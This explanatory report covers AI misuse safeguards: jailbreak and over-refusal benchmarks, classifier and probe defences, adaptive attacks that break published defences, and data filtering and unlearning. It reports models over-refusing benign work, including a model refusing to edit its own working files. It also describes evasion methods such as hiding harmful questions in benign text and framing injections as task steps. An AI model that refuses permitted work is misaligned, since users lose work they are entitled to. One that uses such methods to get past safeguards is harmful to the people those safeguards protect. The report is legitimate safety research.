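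Models differ widely on tests of this kind. In a public contest in November 2026, participants tried to break models without knowing which was which. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Arena's simpler test of open-weight agents, results ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, was the most reliable. An average across models therefore matters very little to an attacker who can choose the weakest one.

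### What over-refusal costs

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest pairs requests like these with unsafe ones, for a total of 450, but it is saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* data. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, and leading models still make errors on its hardest portion. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in that portion.

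Refusal training accounts for only some of these failures. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The user sees a refusal in both cases, but the developer would have to fix them differently. Retraining the model to refuse less would not affect the classifier's blocks, which make up nearly three quarters of the failures.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. The simplest method, used for Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". On a broader set of prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that phrase matching put the refusal rate of GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, while a judge who considered the whole answer put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with an apology and then answered anyway. Phrase matching undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, at 7.0% against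 the judge's 11.5%, because the model tended to decline conversationally. Phrase matching would have ranked the two models correctly but made the gap between them look almost three times as large as it was.

Scientists have more reason than most to complain about refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on identical biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 55 of 60 attempts. Here too the model's training may not be the main cause. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which *RefusalBench* takes as a sign that they came from the service around the model. At the other extreme, three models failed to refuse a set of prompts that they should have refused, so a low refusal rate does not show that a model can tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

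Some over-refusal clearly comes from the model. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when set to work on machine-learning tasks, sometimes mistook its own working files for suspicious third-party code, refused to edit them, and got nothing done. The researchers added a general preamble to their instructions to prevent this. They were honest users, but they were rewording a request to get past a refusal, as a jailbreaker does.

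In the Nemotron figures, training on example answers alone lowered the risk score by 5 points without making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The methods that followed lowered the score by another 5.5 points, but by the end over-refusal had risen by 4.5 percentage points. At those rates, if a model received 10,000 requests that sounded dangerous and 100 of them really were, the retrained model would refuse about 450 more harmless requests than the original. Even if each point off the risk score meant one more dangerous request refused, it would stop only ten or eleven more of those. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests are about nerve gas, but not if they are for rude poems. Refusals can also harm users who are in distress.

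### Whether refusals matter if people can defeat them

One argument for refusal training is that most people don't try very hard to get around it. A contest reported by Gray Swan offers some support. Only 1,179 of its 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model, although all of them had signed up to try. Those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and lost interest, but a casual misuser might do the same.

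Refusals also raise the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost less than $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The tests covered all of each company's safeguards, so these two models' resistance can't be attributed to refusal training alone. A cost of $300 might deter a casual attacker, but a hundred fraudsters who shared the jailbreak would pay $3 each, and they would all choose one of the two models that are cheap to jailbreak.

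A third benefit is that an attacker who keeps trying leaves a record. GAO's prompts set off safeguards of some kind on all four platforms, and one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after they had finished testing and already had what they wanted. Late detection could still help the police if an attack takes weeks to prepare, but would be useless against someone who only wanted the text of a phishing email. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider, and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

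A sceptic can still argue that refusals mostly stop people who would have done little harm. Someone who gives up after one refusal would probably have given up on building a bomb too. Stopping 99% of would-be misusers may therefore prevent much less than 99% of the harm. Suppose refusals stop 990 out of 1,000. If each of the remaining ten would do 99 times as much harm as each person who gave up, refusals prevent only half the harm. If each would do 1,000 times as much, they prevent about 9%.

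The sceptic's argument is strong for attacks that take skill, money and months of work, because anyone determined enough to carry one out will readily spend an evening rewording refused requests. The argument is much weaker for harms that take a single answer, like a threatening message or a fake sexual image of a classmate. A casual user can do as much damage this way as a determined one, and often acts on an impulse that may pass. AI could also weaken the link between determination and harm. If an agent can do most of the work of a fraud by itself, its user no longer needs much patience or skill, and a refusal at the start may be the only obstacle.

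I know of no study that has followed people after a chatbot refused their requests, so I can only guess at the size of the effect. But if the sceptic is right about bombs but wrong about scams, developers should want refusals to be most reliable for everyday crimes. In Arena's test, they were less reliable for fraud than for cyberattacks, with models complying with 18.9% and 11.6% of such requests respectively, according to 凤凰网.

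## Classifiers and account checks around AI models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement the model's refusals by screening requests and answers with safety classifiers and closing the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger them. Researchers have published many defences for language models that stopped nearly every attack in their own tests. But most of those tests were static or used weak attacks, so they were a poor guide to what an adaptive opponent could do.

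### Twelve defences and their assumptions

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several inputs, scored how close each came to the harmful result, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also held a contest in which over 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

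Each type of defence failed because of an assumption its designers made about the attacker. Spotlighting marks the text an AI agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are meant to protect the agent from planted instructions, and their designers assumed that such instructions work by distracting the model from its task. The attack success rate was as low as 1% on a static test but above 95% under the adaptive attack. In one case, the attack presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required, so reminding the model of the task did not stop it.

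Other defences train the model on examples of attacks, which works if future attacks resemble past ones. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a defence of this type, succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% in an adaptive one. Adaptive attacks on Circuit Breakers, another such defence, succeeded 100% of the time.

Four of the defences were separate filters, which rely on attacks looking different from ordinary text. Many successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

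The last two defences rely on a secret. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy task the second time. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, planted instructions probably caused them. MELON assumes that an attacker who doesn't know the dummy task can't write instructions that take effect only in the real run. Automated search found such instructions by chance and succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95%.

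Automated search attacks succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take. They still consider filters useful as one layer of protection, since filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

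Whole models show the same gap between static and adaptive tests. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, first with a fixed collection and then with PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Gemini 3 scored 94.9 on the fixed collection and 20 against PAIR. Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 and 96 on the same tests. The static scores were less than five points apart, so they did not reveal how much more vulnerable Gemini 3 was to an adaptive attack.

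### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written description of what is and isn't allowed, which a language model uses to generate training examples. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The first version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got round this design and what Anthropic replaced it with.

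Attackers had found two ways past the classifiers. They could scatter a harmful question through harmless material so that the first classifier didn't detect it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language, which a classifier that checked only the answer would miss.

Cunningham and colleagues found that both attacks made the model less capable on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would get 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. The large difference between the two suggests that a persistent attacker could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

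The replacement came in three steps. The first was an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the question. Coded language is much easier for the classifier to recognize when its input includes the instructions for the code. But this classifier was larger than the one it replaced, so the system cost 50% more to run.

The second step was to screen all traffic with a classifier that uses less compute and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the better one. A false positive at the first stage doesn't block anyone, so the first classifier can be oversensitive. Together with other improvements, this cut the compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

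The third step replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it produces a long list of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as naive Bayes adds up word scores. The model has to calculate these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, even a small separate classifier needs about 20,000 times as much computation per token as the probe.

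During training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word isn't enough to block an answer. In the final system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the verdict combines both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so it is harder to fool both at once.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version by trying to get it to answer eight questions about weapons. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

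| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

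Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They had found four such jailbreaks for the first system in the table, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

These results are encouraging, but the number of vulnerabilities is small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. According to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had found none for that version, so its failure to find any for the final one is limited evidence that none exist.

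Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% can't be due to the three new steps, because the first system in the table has the same basic design as the original but refused only 0.073% of traffic. A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for particular users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and a biologist may send many such requests.

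### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an outside tester, compared the protections of several companies in a July 2026 test, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

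| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert hadn't tailored their combinations to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

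The last two models' results show only that they resist fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, although it says they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Finding no successful attack in 1,000 random tries is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 300,000 working combinations.

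The prices are useful for comparing models, but they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they don't account for whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues doubt that this omission matters much for the newest models. They cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which found that the loss of capability from jailbreaking disappears as models improve. If so, the large losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude Opus 4 may not protect its successors.

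A universal jailbreak is a demanding target, and someone who wants one answer can settle for less. Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds:

| Model, tested November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra after 24 attempts on biological weapons or 50 on chemical weapons. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded.

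### Why some defences seem to hold

Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they tried, while Anthropic's final system held up for more than 1,700 hours. The results differ partly because the two teams tested different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample resources could break a defence, while Cunningham and colleagues mainly measured how much work an attack took. Outside experts did break the two-stage version of Anthropic's system, but a breakable defence can still be worth having if breaking it takes too much work for most attackers.

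Attackers also had different kinds of feedback. The automated search against the separate filters had access to a confidence score, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. A customer of a commercial service normally sees only whether the request was blocked, so each failure is less informative. Hiding the score slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. Nasr and colleagues' contestants had limited feedback and still succeeded.

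A third difference is how clearly the defender can describe the harm. Anthropic's classifiers look for information about a few kinds of weapon, and the attacker needs that information in the answer. Disguising it well enough to get past the classifier may also make it less useful to the attacker. Prompt injection has no such content to look for. If a planted instruction gets an agent to delete a file or send an email, the action looks the same as one the user asked for. Limiting what the agent can do, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it sends money, may work better than trying to recognize every malicious instruction.

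Finally, Nasr and colleagues attacked fixed targets, but a company running a commercial service can study an attack and retrain its classifiers. Such repairs help most when the company learns of a jailbreak before many people have used it.

### Account bans and trusted access

Classifiers and account bans work better together. The people who attacked Anthropic's final system made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. If an operator closed each account after 50 blocked requests, and the classifiers blocked nearly every attempt, the same search would take about 4,000 accounts. But if one in 35 attempts succeeds, an attacker will often get an answer before losing an account.

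Flagging accounts by their number of blocked requests would also catch honest customers. If classifiers wrongly block 0.05% of requests, a business that sends 100,000 through an automated tool will have about 50 blocked. So the operator has to look at what the requests were and how they relate to each other.

Anthropic required customers using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. These records let investigators notice a harmful project spread over many conversations, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time would miss. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy was a real drawback with customers. A hospital or law firm, for example, may be unwilling to leave confidential material on someone else's servers.

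Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because a new email address is much easier to get than a new identity. But criminals can use stolen documents, and some honest people will go elsewhere to avoid handing theirs over. Attackers can also move to another provider.

Companies can also use identity checks to give some people more access. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Vetting users reduces the need to guess their purpose from the wording of each request. However, it favours established organizations over independent researchers, and it makes trusted users' accounts worth stealing.

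### Why cybersecurity produces so many false positives

Vetting is especially useful in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. A company's engineer may ask a model to find flaws in software to fix them, and a criminal may ask to exploit them. Suppose 1,000 people submit the same code with the same request, and ten are criminals. Given only the text, a classifier must either block all 1,000, with 990 false positives, or allow them all, including the ten criminals. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the requests are identical.

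Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
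| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false positives |

Many people in the second group are doing their ordinary jobs. Anthropic also deliberately blocks part of the third group as a "safety margin", so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary should reach only requests unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

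Anthropic later reduced the effect of false positives by sending blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling users when it did so. An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked then gets a weaker answer instead of no answer. This works only if it is safe for the older model to answer the harmful requests that are also sent to it.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the safety margin became the centre of a dispute with the US government. On launch day, the red-team lead of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote that his team had jailbroken the model within a few hours of getting access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the jailbreak got the model to give malicious answers to single questions and, after two more days of work, could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps.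 He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed such controls.

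The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagreed about what this meant. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

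Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the report very differently. Several less capable models that Anthropic tested found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. In its view, the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

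Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the outputs in the report. It is less strong evidence about what else the technique could make the model do. Someone who gets a model to do one routine task it should have blocked might, with more work, get it to do something worse. The published accounts don't show whether anyone had done so with Fable 5.

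The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do against an attacker who changed the technique to get past it.

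### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

People use "jailbreak" for anything from a rude joke to help with a cyberattack. One researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only got past the model's conversational refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. Software companies rate the severity of security flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI companies had no similar scale for jailbreaks.

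In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A jailbreak that scores 0 on the first point gets an overall rating of 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly, but the same output would rate 0 today because every scanner can already find it. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would presumably rate 0 too.

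Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good. But when those tools include other companies' models, each company's standard depends on how careless the others are. If five companies release models that can do the same damage, each can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreaks as harmless.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to the software scoring system and reports that it grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria resemble some of those in Anthropic's draft.

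A shared scale could help outside researchers who report jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how serious the problems are, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Companies that adopted a shared scale would still have to revisit their ratings, because a technique known only to one careful researcher becomes much more dangerous once somebody posts it online.

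## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

Refusals and classifiers are meant to stop users from getting at dangerous knowledge in the model, while data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it. A jailbreak can expose knowledge the model already has, perhaps with one lucky wording, but it can't get the model to recite a laboratory method it never learned. The attacker has to find the missing information and supply it, either in the prompt or by retraining the model. A capable model may still work some of it out from related facts, so filtering a subject doesn't guarantee that the model is ignorant of it.

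### How filtering works

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents or more, far too many for people to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built an automatic filter that works in four steps:

1. **Choose a subject.** They chose biology that might help someone make a weapon. A public collection of 24,453 scientific documents, selected as a fairly harmless stand-in for more dangerous material, showed what to look for.
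2. **Screen everything cheaply.** A language model listed telling terms from those documents, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in. About 92% of the main collection passed at this point.
3. **Check the doubtful documents.** A small classifier read the flagged documents and judged which ones really contained unwanted material.
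4. **Train the model on the rest.**

The lightweight search keeps computation low, and running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The first stage in Anthropic's classifiers is lightweight for the same reason.

The third step reduces false positives. O'Brien and colleagues used a smaller, higher-quality collection at the end of training. The word search flagged 9.4% of its documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. For the main collection, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, because they would rather lose harmless documents than miss dangerous ones.

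Models can also pick up knowledge from short passages in documents about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forbidden subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also preserved more knowledge of biology.

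### What a filtered model can withstand

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered models on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. But all the models were weak even for their size, and standard tests might miss subtler damage from filtering.

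The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

They also held up when nobody was attacking. Companies often retrain open-weight models on their own documents, which can remove protections by accident. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

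Filtering failed when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a certain scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason, so an AI agent with a search engine could find much of the missing information by itself. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's use of the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

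Filtering is more useful when the knowledge is hard to find, for example because it is scattered through thousands of specialist papers and the attacker doesn't know which ones to look for. If one web search turns it up, the attacker could have read it without a model, though the model might still explain it or help to apply it.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 can keep going at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such retraining run at about $50, less than the $278 that FAR.AI estimated for finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

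The $50 figure applies only if the attacker already has suitable text, and getting that text may be the harder part. The public biology collection is part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise, but they note that nobody has a good understanding of how much the material's quality matters.

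Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the filtered material is easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without them. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

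Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results offer some evidence that controlling data would work, because the models needed sequences from a particular family of viruses to become good at that family and didn't readily generalize from others. Controlling data would be much harder for knowledge that is already in thousands of published papers.

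### Unlearning and defences against retraining

Filtering has to happen before training, which is the most expensive part of making a model. *Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, retrains the model so that dangerous text produces random-looking internal activity, while activity on other text stays much the same.

Retraining usually restores unlearned knowledge quickly. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Unlearning seems to disrupt the model's access to knowledge while leaving much of it in place, so the attacker is again restoring access to something the model already has. Filtering leaves much less knowledge in the model to recover.

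*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined the two approaches. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they ran one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Protection of a model with about 1 billion parameters | Retraining needed to undo it |
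|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with reverse steps during training | 2.09 million tokens |

The reverse steps made the attack about 20 times as long, with little loss of general ability, and the advantage grew with model size. But 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel, so the attacker now needs about 20 novels' worth of medical text instead of one. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and were tested on how well they predicted medical articles, not on answering questions.

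Other defences leave the capability in the model but are designed to make malicious retraining fail. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 of them and found two basic strategies. *Anchoring* is meant to stop retraining from moving the model towards harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* lets retraining make the model harmful but ruins its general abilities in the process, so the model is useless to the attacker.

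Most developers of these defences had tested them against a fixed retraining procedure that wasn't adapted to the defence. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six of the 15 with a method that was adapted. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points, and the models generally remained as capable as before. The defences had blocked the attack their designers expected, but other attacks achieved the same result. The researchers didn't attack the other nine defences, although those use the same two strategies.

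Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an adaptive attacker can unlock any harmful capability still in the model, and that lasting protection may require removing the capability. They consider removal impractical at present. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it is practical for a narrow body of facts, at least in small models. Leaving material out of the training data seems less likely to remove the ability to write a threatening letter, since the same ability produces ordinary letters.

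### Why open weights favour the attacker

A company that runs its own model can keep dangerous knowledge in it and restrict who can use that knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise. Only the company's software can add the marker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the knowledge out and giving trusted users a separate database that the model can consult. Both methods depend on the company controlling the software around the model. Someone who downloads the model controls that software too, and could add the marker.

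The downloader can also make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and no operator will see them or close an account. Each attempt takes only time and electricity, and the downloader can test the result in private before using it. If one person succeeds and posts the retrained model online, others can use it without spending the $50 or searching for suitable text.

Anthropic could add a classifier for every customer after the Amazon report, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, anyone can keep the old one. The protection therefore has to withstand every attack people will invent for as long as the model is worth using.

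Filtering one open-weight model also does little good if another equally capable one is unfiltered. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and sensitive biology tasks that the safety organization SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How long closed models keep a capability scarce

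Open-weight models also limit how long the protections on closed models matter. If attackers can download a model that does the same thing, they don't need to jailbreak the closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago closed models had reached the scores of leading open ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

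The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, while in May Epoch AI had estimated an average of four months for overall ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a lag in cybersecurity of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

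These estimates may be too short because developers can tune their models to well-known tests, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of about four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions.

If the safeguards on a closed model hold, they keep a new capability scarce for perhaps three to ten months after release. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same hacking tools. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western intelligence agencies that AI's powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to people with good intentions. That is true of the abilities that open models already have, but the newest ones are still confined to closed models.

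The delay is useful only if defenders act during it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. No safeguard on a closed model can prevent this, but Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

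### Filtering when nobody is attacking

Developers also filter out toxic text, such as slurs and abuse, so that chatbots don't insult people who have done nothing to provoke it. Nobody is trying to put the toxicity back, so it doesn't matter whether someone could do so for $50. Rathi and Radford review earlier work which found that models trained on filtered text produce less toxicity, but are also worse at recognizing it and harder to train to respond well to toxic messages. A chatbot has to recognize cruelty to help a teenager who pastes in a cruel message from a classmate and asks how to reply.

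This problem doesn't seem to arise with specialist knowledge, at least with token filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the rest normally. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic messages consist mostly of familiar words, so to recognize them a model needs some experience of how people use those words to hurt each other.

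O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without that part lacks them. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on rare facts, so it can emerge from almost any large collection of human writing. The researchers found that filtering out toxic and harmful text did not consistently make a model more resistant to malicious retraining.

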